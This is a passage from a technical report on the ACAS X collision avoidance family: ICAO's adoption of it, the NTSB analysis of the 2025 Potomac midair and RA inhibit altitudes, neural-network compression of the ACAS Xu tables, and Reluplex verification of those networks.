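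The panel had put the ACAS III provisions in a separate part of its proposal, so ICAO could adopt the rest without them. The ACAS III provisions share definitions with planned rules on "detect and avoid" systems, which help remotely piloted aircraft keep clear of other traffic, and ICAO may be waiting for those rules before adopting the provisions. ACAS Xu has a complete equipment standard but, as far as the Fijian summary shows, is not included in Annex 10. The EU's carriage requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

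### Did ICAO only ratify the work of others?

Much of the record supports the view that ICAO simply ratified an American and European specification. The FAA funded the development of ACAS X, and RTCA and EUROCAE published the MOPS before the Air Navigation Commission first reviewed the proposal. Under the annex, equipment built to DO-385 or ED-256 meets ICAO's requirements, and a government that wants to examine the algorithms has to get those documents from RTCA or EUROCAE. ICAO reported a 20% reduction in NMACs but did not name the evaluations behind it.

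ICAO had good reasons to leave the logic to RTCA and EUROCAE. Two aircraft from different countries must choose compatible manoeuvres within seconds, so they need the same coordination messages, which the annex specifies bit by bit. Their logic can differ, since ACAS Xa is designed to work with TCAS II. If the annex contained the decision table, every correction would go through a procedure that took 32 months for Amendment 91. Because the table is in the MOPS, RTCA and EUROCAE could add Change Proposal 1 without another vote at ICAO. The drawback is that the system's logic can change without the consent of the governments that accepted it.

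Few governments could have checked the safety case themselves, and a longer consultation would not have given most states the radar data and computing power that EUROCONTROL used for its study. Relying on a second opinion from an organisation that did not design the system is more realistic, and EUROCONTROL largely provided one. European experts had helped to write the standard, so EUROCONTROL was not a complete outsider, but it published results unfavourable to ACAS Xa as well as favourable ones.

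ICAO's own review improved the text by removing the claim that ACAS X was better in every category, and work on the amendment exposed errors about existing equipment. The review's main achievement was a common set of rules that lets ACAS Xa and TCAS II fly in the same airspace. It added little evidence that ACAS Xa is safer, and governments still depend on American and European studies for that evidence.

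## Evidence from the 2025 Washington collision and from service

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS II worked as designed but gave the crew no instruction to manoeuvre. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of what TCAS II did and what ACAS X might have done.

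### Why the crew received no RA

Nineteen seconds before the collision, the airliner's crew heard "Traffic, traffic". This announcement does not give the other aircraft's position, so they would have had to find that aircraft on the display before looking outside. They were busy lining up with the runway, at night and in gusty wind, and PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. The NTSB thought it unlikely that they made a focused search. Investigators later had two other PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator, with a TA at about the same point. One crew rated the workload at 7 on a ten-point scale, and its captain decided to abandon the landing.

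An RA normally follows the TA if the danger grows, but TCAS II issues no RAs below 900 feet above the ground in a descent or below 1,100 feet in a climb. In the investigators' reconstruction, 48 seconds before the collision, the helicopter was at about 260 feet and the airliner was about 500 feet above it. The airliner was therefore below the 900-foot limit well before an RA would have been due. Investigators asked five PSA pilots about these limits, and only one knew the height at which RAs stop.

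These inhibit altitudes date from the early days of TCAS. Aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger RAs in aircraft about to land, so the designers switched RAs off at low heights. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these false alarms, but nobody lowered the limits.

ACAS Xa replaces the hand-written logic of TCAS II but keeps its height limits, which the software applies in flight, separately from the decision table. These limits mattered more in this encounter than the logic did.

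### Replaying the encounter

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the ACAS X method originated, simulated the encounter with different equipment. The aircraft positions came either from radar, which updated every 4.7 seconds, or from a more accurate second-by-second reconstruction that also used the flight recorders. The laboratory simulated each combination of equipment at least 100 times, with different sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored TAs and obeyed every RA, responding 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after any later one.

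The simulation did not represent the size of the aircraft, so the laboratory counted NMACs instead of collisions. By its estimate, a collision is about a tenth as likely as an NMAC. The main results were:

| Airliner | Lowest height for RAs in a descent | Helicopter | NMAC risk compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 900 feet | No system | – |
| TCAS II | 300 feet | No system | More than 65% lower |
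| ACAS Xa | 300 feet | No system | More than 90% lower |
| TCAS II | 900 feet | Draft version of ACAS Xr | More than 50% lower |

With its present limits, ACAS Xa would have issued the TA about 27 seconds before the collision, 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II, but it would not have issued an RA. Since the simulated pilots did not respond to TAs, this version could not have reduced the NMAC risk in the simulation. Real pilots might have used the extra 8 seconds to find the helicopter, but the simulation did not estimate how likely that was.

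Most of the improvement comes from the lower height limit. If the risk with today's TCAS II is 100, lowering the limit to 300 feet reduces it to at most 35, and also switching to ACAS Xa reduces it to at most 10. If the true values are close to these bounds, the lower limit accounts for about 65 points of the 90-point reduction and ACAS Xa's logic for about 25. Once the lower limit allows RAs, the logic still makes a substantial difference, since ACAS Xa would leave less than a third of the risk that TCAS II would.

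ACAS Xr helped by alerting the helicopter, which had to do all the avoiding because the airliner still received no RA. The draft version stops issuing alerts when the helicopter is below 200 feet, so in some runs the helicopter received none. The highest recommended altitude on that stretch of the helicopter route was 200 feet, so a crew that kept to it would have been flying where the draft system gives no alerts. Lincoln Laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit if the cut-off were 100 feet.

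### What a single accident can show

The simulations are strong evidence that the height limit blocked an advisory that could have prevented this collision. The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have followed an RA, because PSA trained its pilots to obey RAs even against a controller's instructions.

The 100 runs are much weaker evidence about what lower limits would do elsewhere, because they varied the sensor errors but not the encounter. If an NMAC occurs in 10 of 100 runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, but that describes only the uncertainty about the Potomac encounter. EUROCONTROL's study of ACAS Xa, by contrast, used 9 million different encounters.

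The choice of encounter also favours any change that allows more RAs. Investigators studied this encounter because it ended in a collision, so an extra RA could hardly make the outcome worse. Replaying an accident is therefore almost useless for assessing induced risk, the NMACs that a system itself causes. For example, an RA near an airport could send a landing airliner back up towards departing traffic.

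Such encounters are common around Reagan National. From October 2021 to December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Helicopters on the two routes nearest the airport came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing aeroplane 5 or 6 times a month. With lower altitude limits for RAs, some of these encounters would produce useful RAs, and others would produce RAs that interrupted safe landings. Estimating how often each would happen requires simulations of ordinary low-altitude traffic.

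The assumption about pilots is also less certain near the ground. A crew at 300 feet may be turning, slowing down and watching the runway, and may take longer than 5 seconds to begin a climb. The simulator sessions tested how crews coped with a TA during the approach, not whether they would follow an RA.

### The recommendations

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations after the collision. Six directly concern ACAS X:

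| Number | Addressed to | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| A-26-32 | FAA | Require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS |
| A-26-33 | FAA | Require operators to retrofit it on existing aircraft that must carry TCAS |
| A-26-34 | FAA | Evaluate whether ACAS Xa could issue TAs and RAs at lower heights |
| A-26-35 | FAA | If this is safe, require retrofits with the lower limits |
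| A-26-36 | FAA | Require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, once its standard is published |
| A-26-57 | RTCA | Finish and publish the equipment standard for ACAS Xr |

The accident most strongly supports A-26-34. It gives little support to A-26-32 and A-26-33, because the present version of ACAS Xa would not have issued an RA. For those two, the NTSB relies on general studies, citing FAA results that show a 20% improvement in safety and 65% fewer alerts. The NTSB did not ask for the first retrofit to wait until the study of lower limits is complete, so airlines might have to modify the same aircraft twice.

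The recommendation on ACAS Xr depends on a system still in development. In January 2026 its standard was only a draft, no equipment was available, and the developers were still evaluating the height below which it should stop alerting. The design may change, so the 50% benefit found in simulation may not apply to the final version.

In a letter of 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to reply within 90 days, by 18 May. The FAA does not appear to have published a reply to the five ACAS X recommendations addressed to it. In July, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) complained of slow progress on the recommendations as a whole, writing in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps behind the collision. Daleo (2026) reported in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*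 that 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open as of 20 November. A recommendation can remain open while work on it proceeds, and technical work on the height limits has begun.

### Could the limits be lower?

After the accident, RTCA's committee on collision avoidance, SC-147, set up a small group to consider changes to alerts at low altitude. NASA supported the group with a study of pilots' opinions. For *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) showed pilots storyboards of imagined encounters in a four-hour online session. The storyboards included the cockpit displays, with ACAS Xa behaving either as it does now or with modified alerts. After each encounter, the pilots filled in a questionnaire and discussed it.

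The pilots unanimously favoured lower limits, provided that these did not significantly increase nuisance alerts close to the ground. Whether lower limits would do so is the main open question, and a discussion of storyboards cannot answer it. The study is evidence that pilots do not object in principle to RAs at low heights, but it did not measure how quickly or how well they would fly one.

The pilots considered a proposed RA limit of 500 feet, but the Lincoln Laboratory results are for 300. The Washington collision happened at about 300 feet. At 10 feet per second, a typical descent rate for an airliner coming in to land, the airliner would have passed 500 feet about 20 seconds before impact. In its lowest band, TCAS II issues RAs about 15 seconds before closest approach, so a 500-foot limit might also have blocked the RA. ACAS Xa can alert earlier and might just have had time. The 90%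 reduction should not be used to support a 500-foot limit without a new simulation.

Lower limits would probably need different rules for different advisories. ACAS Xa already stops advising descents at a greater height than it stops advising climbs, because an aircraft descending near the ground could hit it. Climbing or levelling off is safer, but a crew about to land would have to abandon the approach to do so.

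### Congress and the two kinds of equipment

Much of the political debate has been about ADS-B In, which is easy to confuse with ACAS X because ACAS X also uses it. Basic ADS-B In applications show pilots where other aircraft are and can warn about them, but they do not tell pilots how to respond to a conflict, as The Air Current points out. They also rely entirely on position data sent by other aircraft or ground stations, whereas ACAS X checks such data by interrogation.

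In this accident, ADS-B In would have improved awareness more than ACAS Xa. In the NTSB's simulation, an ADS-B In system gave the airliner's crew a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, including the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. A second warning came at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B, so its position would have reached the airliner through a ground service that rebroadcasts radar tracks. At the time, no manufacturer had an approved ADS-B In product for the CRJ700.

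Two bills took different approaches. The Senate's ROTOR Act concentrated on ADS-B In, for both civil and military aircraft. The House of Representatives' ALERT Act also dealt with ACAS X. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* summarizes the amended version, which would have required the FAA to:

- evaluate lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa within 180 days;
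- propose a rule within 32 months at the latest that makes ACAS Xa compulsory on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, with a deadline no later than the end of 2031;
- allow until the end of 2033 for any upgrade to a revised standard, such as one with lower limits;
- work with the standards body to finish the ACAS Xr standard by the end of 2026, and then require ACAS Xr on civil rotorcraft in Class B airspace.

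The FAA could have extended the deadlines for ACAS Xa by up to two years, so even under the more ambitious bill, some airliners might have flown with TCAS II until 2033, fifteen years after the ACAS Xa standard came out.

The ACAS Xr requirement left out military aircraft, so it would not have applied to the Army helicopter in the accident. The NTSB had criticized the same gap in an earlier version of the bill. It also feared that requiring a committee to consider a long list of matters first might hinder the introduction of ACAS Xa.

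A separate part of the House bill required ADS-B In on most other civil aircraft and allowed portable devices if the FAA found them equally safe. The accident shows how pilots could miss a warning on a portable device. The helicopter pilots' tablets could have displayed one 48 seconds before the collision, but the tablets' sound did not reach their helmets, and Army pilots told investigators that they were too busy to watch the screen when flying low along these routes.

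On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement on the civil provisions, including a requirement for ADS-B In on aircraft that already have to broadcast ADS-B. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft. On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final text agreed with the House committee and both armed services committees. The text requires ADS-B In and narrows the exemption that let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position. Congress had not yet passed it.

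It is not clear whether the agreed text keeps the House's requirements for ACAS X. If it does not, airlines could comply by adding an ADS-B receiver and display while keeping TCAS II. Their crews would know more about nearby traffic, but the RAs would still come from TCAS II and stop at 900 feet.

### Why ACAS Xa has no service record

As of January 2026, no aircraft was flying with an operational ACAS Xa system, according to the NTSB. Airlines that wanted to fit it to a CRJ could not buy the hardware. The close monitoring that EUROCONTROL recommended therefore cannot begin, and everything known about the system's safety comes from simulations, proofs and tests rather than from airline service.

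The NTSB gives Europe's late approval as one reason for the slow adoption of ACAS Xa. Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace, which ruled out ACAS Xa until March 2025, more than six years after RTCA completed the standard. The other reason is that airlines do not have to switch. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely. An airline would have to switch only if it could no longer get parts for its TCAS units.

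Airlines also have little commercial reason to buy an optional system. The 20% reduction in risk is worth having across a continent, but a single airline would probably never notice it. Fewer unnecessary RAs are easier to notice, although most flights have no RA at all. The first customer also has to pay for installation and training without other airlines' experience to learn from, and manufacturers have little reason to develop a product before customers ask for it. An airline can wait without losing compatibility, because ACAS Xa coordinates with TCAS II.

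Old versions of TCAS II can stay in use for many years. The accident airliner still had version 7.0, more than sixteen years after version 7.1 corrected the reversal logic. The United States, unlike Europe, had never required airlines to upgrade. The difference between the versions did not matter in this encounter.

TCAS II has a long service record, which included signs of danger around Washington before the collision. From April 2023 to March 2025, ground receivers recorded about 15 RAs a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National, and helicopters often triggered RAs in airliners approaching the airport. Before the accident, the FAA's data-sharing programme had access to these records but did not actively monitor them. Helicopter operators were largely unaware of the problem because crews without TCAS do not hear the RAs their aircraft trigger in others. One operator changed its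 procedures when it learned that its aircraft had been involved in RAs. The NTSB has asked the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in an RA, which it could do with equipment airliners already carry.

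## Replacing the ACAS Xu table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, looked up its turn advice in a table that was too large for the computers in most certified aircraft. From 2016, researchers at Stanford University, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory published ways to compress an early version of the table, including neural networks that took up about a thousandth of the space. The FAA supported the work, but the ACAS Xu standard of 2020 still uses tables.

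### Why turns need a larger table

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for traffic. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) therefore requires ACAS Xu to guide the remote pilot away from traffic early and to issue RAs if a collision becomes likely. The system must also handle aircraft without transponders, which it detects with sensors such as radar.

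Many drones cannot climb as fast as an airliner. As Katz and colleagues explain, ACAS Xu therefore sets lower target climb and descent rates and makes up for them by advising turns. Separate parts of the software work out the vertical and horizontal advice. Like the ACAS Xa table, the vertical table reduces the horizontal situation to a single number. The horizontal table does the opposite, describing the horizontal situation in detail and reducing the vertical one to a single number:

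| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's |
| v_own | Ownship's speed |
| v_int | Intruder's speed |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The table gives a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second.

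The table has to include speed because it determines how much room a turn takes. An aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second flies a circle with a radius of about 1,900 feet at 100 feet per second, and about 15,300 feet at 800 feet per second. Other differences between aircraft don't need their own variables, since the software can penalize manoeuvres in flight that a particular aircraft performs badly.

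The number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. The early ACAS Xu table had 120 million states, compared with 8.7 million in the simple vertical table of 2011. It used 5 previous advisories and 9 values of τ, which leaves about 2.7 million combinations of the other five variables, or roughly 19 values for each. With five scores per state and 4 bytes per score, the size is

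120 million × 5 × 4 bytes = 2.4 gigabytes

Halving the grid spacing for those five variables would multiply the size by 2⁵ = 32, to about 77 gigabytes. The optimization originally produced an even larger table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers reduced it by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly.

Turns also complicate coordination, because the best combination of directions depends on how the aircraft meet. Two aircraft approaching head-on should turn in the same direction (both right, for example), but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. The best combination is less obvious when their paths cross at an angle. ACAS Xu therefore has a separate computed table for choosing which restriction to send to the other aircraft.

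### Why 2 gigabytes was too much

Modern computers handle 2 gigabytes easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted ACAS Xu to run on existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) states that there was no formal limit on storage, but that less than 120 megabytes would be small enough.

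Storing each score in 2 bytes instead of 4 had worked for ACAS Xa with no appreciable loss of performance, but the ACAS Xu table would still take up 1.2 gigabytes, ten times too much. Ordinary file compression doesn't help either, because the software would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it.

In the first paper on the subject, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried a method they called origami. They split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories. Many were nearly identical, or became so when the researchers swapped left and right, so one copy could replace several. A tolerance setting determined how similar two tables had to be to share a copy.

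The 2018 paper also considered standard statistical methods. Linear regression, which fits a single weighted sum to the whole table, had a typical error of 17.9. This is about the standard deviation of the scores themselves, so it did little better than predicting the average score everywhere. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no questions, did better:

| Method | Size (megabytes) | States where the best advisory changes |
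|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2,400 | – |
| Origami, strictest tolerance | 813 | 0.34% |
| Origami, second strictest | 493 | 0.36% |
| Origami, second loosest | 447 | 5.98% |
| Origami, loosest | 173 | 11.61% |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 | More than 6% |
| One large neural network | 2.4 | 2.07% |

Strict origami is the most faithful method and would be the natural choice with enough memory, but no version of it fits into 120 megabytes. At that size, the neural network is clearly the most accurate.

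### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It passes its inputs through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias. In the networks for ACAS Xu, the unit then applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

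This replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. For a whole layer, the calculation is

next layer = ReLU(W × previous layer + b)

where W contains the weights and b the biases. The layers between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden layers. The output layer leaves out the ReLU, so a score can be negative.

In an invented example, a single unit computes ReLU(1 − r/10,000), where r is the distance to the intruder in feet. The result is 1 when the aircraft are in the same place, falls steadily to 0 at 10,000 feet and stays there. Adding units that bend at other distances produces a curve made of straight pieces. With several inputs, the pieces are flat surfaces that join at their edges. The network's scores therefore change continuously, although the best advisory can still change suddenly where the scores of two advisories cross. Because the pieces are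 flat, researchers can use methods for linear equations to prove properties of the network.

### Training on the table

Training a network means adjusting its weights and biases, a little at a time, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on a set of examples. Here the examples were the states in the table, with their scores. Researchers usually test a network on examples they kept out of the training, to see how it handles new cases. In this project the aim was to reproduce a known table, so the researchers could compare the network with the table at every grid point, but not between grid points, where the table has no entries.

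The usual loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the correct one. It suits this task badly because the best two advisories often have almost the same score. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a score of 1.0 and a weak right turn 1.2, where lower is better. One network estimates 0.85 and 1.35, and another estimates 1.15 and 1.05. Every estimate is off by 0.15, so both networks have the same squared error, but the second one advises the wrong turn.

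The researchers could have trained the network to name only the best advisory. But ACAS Xu needs the scores themselves, because it averages them over the possible positions of the intruder and combines them when there are several intruders. They therefore used an asymmetric loss:

loss = Σ wₐ × (network's cost for a − table's cost for a)²

The weight wₐ is larger for errors in a direction that could change the choice of advisory, even if they are too small to change it. This happens when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of another. The increase is four times as great for the best advisory because there are four others for each best one. In the example, the second network makes both of these errors and gets a larger loss, while the first makes neither.

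With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. The asymmetric loss raised this to between 90% and 94%. Agreement over all states was higher, at about 98%, because it includes states where the correct advisory is clear of conflict. In the other 2%, about 2.4 million states, the network's best advisory differs from the table's. Like the counterexample percentages for ACAS Xa, the 2% figure is not weighted by how often each state occurs.

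The network was much less accurate at reproducing the table's alternatives to the best advisory. Its top two advisories, or their order, differed from the table's in 24% of states. This could matter when another aircraft's coordination message rules out the best advisory and the system must use the next one. Julian and colleagues left coordinated encounters to future work in their 2016 paper.

### From one network to 45

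The large network saved memory but took about 50 times as long as looking up the table. ACAS Xu may have to track 30 intruders, with several possible positions for each, and work out its advice every second, which can require hundreds of calculations a second on an old processor. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen first tried removing connections from the network, but its errors had doubled by the time they had removed 60%.

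They then divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the 5 previous advisories and 9 values of τ, and trained a small network on each. In flight, the software runs only the network that matches the situation. The calculation became slightly faster than the table lookup. Training took about two hours per network, so four graphics processors could produce a full set in a day. However, the scores can now jump when τ changes enough for the software to switch networks.

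The 45 networks that researchers now use as a test each have five inputs, ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int. They have six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The number of weights and biases in each network is

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305

For all 45, this makes about 599,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes, the same as for the large network.

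The first set of small networks did worse than the table in simulation, and Julian and colleagues found two causes. One was the table's penalty for declaring an encounter over while the aircraft are still heading to within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty applies only inside a sharply defined band of states, so the scores change abruptly at the band's edges. A small ReLU network cannot reproduce such abrupt changes well, and trying to do so made its other scores less accurate. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the software calculate it separately.

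The other cause was the asymmetric loss itself, which encourages the network to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the rest. The developers tune ACAS Xu with penalties that it applies in flight, for example to stop it ending a strong turn too early. The exaggerated gaps often made these penalties too small to change the advisory. The researchers solved this by including the penalties when they determined the best advisory for training.

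They tested each version in 10 million simulated encounters:

| System | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Sharp penalty calculated separately | 156 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| In-flight penalties also included in training | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

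(In a split alert, the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict and then has to alert again.)

The final networks were about as safe as the table in these simulations. The 1.4% difference in NMACs, about 21 out of nearly 1,500 if all encounters had equal weight, could easily be due to chance. Reversals rose by 16%.

The first set of networks allowed 25% more NMACs than the table, even though its plotted advice looked very similar. A close fit to the table is therefore not enough to judge a network by. Small errors can matter more over a whole encounter than they seem to at individual grid points, because each advisory changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one.

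In a few cases, the networks avoided an NMAC that the table did not, and in one simulated encounter they alerted seven seconds earlier. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the software using the nearest grid point in the table, while the networks gave smoother results. Part of the networks' advantage may therefore come from this crude lookup, and interpolating between grid points, as Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X doing, might have achieved the same. The 2016 paper adds that its encounters were mostly near misses, so a lower alert rate there may not mean fewer alerts in ordinary traffic.

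The networks in the 2018 paper had 45 units per hidden layer, while the public networks that other researchers have studied have 50. The paper's simulation results are a good indication of how well the method works, but they may not apply exactly to the public networks.

### What was standardized

The equipment standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386/ED-275, came out in December 2020. Its second volume sets out the algorithms in the programming language Julia, with one module for tracking other aircraft and another for choosing advisories. In the volume's introduction, EUROCAE refers readers to another document for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables". The standardized logic therefore uses tables, like the rest of the ACAS X family.

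The standard covers en-route airspace, not the areas around airports, and by default the system issues no RAs below 1,000 feet. Manufacturers can change that limit under an appendix to the standard. They can also stretch or shrink the encounter geometry before the lookup, so that the same table alerts earlier or later for particular intruders. The validation of the standard did not cover these options, and a manufacturer that uses them has to make its own safety case.

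No standardized ACAS X variant appears to contain a neural network. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes the ACAS X logic as a numeric table and mentions neural compression only as something that recent work "has explored". ACAS X developers co-wrote the review, including Mykel Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote both compression papers, so they would have known if a standard had adopted the networks. Pagetti's 2023 slides on certifying machine learning likewise describe the networks as a proposal from Stanford. The slides give the size of the tables as 4 gigabytes, so the memory problem remained.

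The networks probably stayed out of the standard because they would have been hard to certify. In 2016 the researchers who compressed the table acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about neural networks, and two years later they wrote that using them in certified safety-critical avionics would be unprecedented. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but certifying the networks would have required a new kind of evidence that simulations alone could not provide.

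According to EUROCONTROL, Europe had not approved ACAS Xu for use in its airspace by April 2025. EUROCAE has been drafting a revised standard, ED-275A, with a target date of June 2026.

### The networks that researchers study

The 45 networks became widely known through *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which used them to test a new proof method and described them as an early prototype. They appeared more than three years before the standard. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) also calls them an early prototype in its title, but other papers often call the networks simply the ACAS Xu networks.

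The networks reproduce only part of even the prototype. They score turns against one intruder whose position and speed are known exactly. The tracker, the vertical advice, the coordination with other aircraft and the penalties added in flight are all outside the networks. Finding an error in a network, or proving that it behaves correctly, therefore does not show the same of the standardized ACAS Xu.

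The networks are much more convenient for computer scientists than the real system. They take up less than 3 megabytes and are freely available, whereas EUROCAE charges non-members €630 for the first volume of the standard and €560 for the second.

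## Proofs about single decisions of the networks

Simulations can only sample the advice that the compressed ACAS Xu networks give between the table's grid points. In the 2017 Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues showed how to prove that a network does not give a certain kind of wrong advice anywhere in a range of situations. Earlier specialized tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, while each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers.

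### Why the problem is hard

A verification query consists of a network, a permitted range for each input and a description of a forbidden output. The ranges together form a box, which the solver searches for an input that produces the forbidden output. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the box.

ReLU units make these proofs difficult. The weighted sums in a network and the limits on its inputs are linear constraints, and standard methods solve large sets of them quickly. But each ReLU unit is either inactive, with an output of zero, or active, with an output equal to its weighted sum. It is linear in either state, so a solver could fix the state of every unit, solve the resulting linear problem and repeat this for every other combination of states. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2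 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but that a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The check consists of running the network on the proposed counterexample. For the harder half of the proof, they showed that a ReLU network can represent any instance of 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can calculate "or":

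q₁ or q₂ or q₃ = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

When all three values are 0, the result is 0. When at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the result is 1. "Not q" is simply 1 − q. Adding up the results for n conditions gives n only if every condition holds, so asking whether the network can output n is the same as solving the original problem. (Additional ReLU units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

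NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. But general-purpose solvers also did badly on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues gave five such solvers eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi answered three, taking about a second for each. Gurobi was fast when it did not have to consider the states of units separately, and ran out of time whenever it did. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

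### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and keeps a table of equations that relate them. It can set some variables freely and calculates the others from them. If a free variable is outside its permitted range, simplex moves it inside. If a calculated variable is outside its range, simplex first rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps roles with a free one, a step called a pivot. If a calculated variable is out of range and no free variable can be changed within its own range to bring it closer, the constraints have no solution.

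Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by a pair of variables, b for the total before the ReLU and f for the value after it. Equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one. The requirement that f = max(0, b) is separate, and Reluplex allows trial values to break it for a while. The search then goes as follows:

1. If any variable is out of range, correct it with simplex steps.
2. If all variables are in range but some pair breaks f = max(0, b), change b or f to repair the pair, then return to step 1.
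3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other.
4. Stop when all ranges and pairs are correct, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

The paper's example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

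The question is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
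| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The last row is the answer: an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. Trying both states of both units would have meant up to four linear problems, but Reluplex never had to split. (The paper describes the output as always equal to the input. With these equations it is the absolute value of the input, which makes no difference between 0 and 1.)

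Reluplex relies heavily on bounds to prove that no solution exists. Suppose x is at most 0.4. Then f₁ is at most 0.4 and f₂ is zero, so y cannot reach 0.5 and the search ends immediately. Reluplex calculates such bounds throughout the search. They often determine the state of a unit, because a unit whose total cannot be negative must be active. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the states of all the others. When two bounds contradict each other, Reluplex also identifies the split that caused the conflict and abandons all later splits that depend on it. The deepest nesting in the results is 69 splits, far below 300.

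### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. In these networks the advisory with the lowest score is the best. Three of the properties, with their bounds, are:

- **Property 1.** The intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (9.2 nautical miles) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. "Clear of conflict" must then have a score of at most 1,500.
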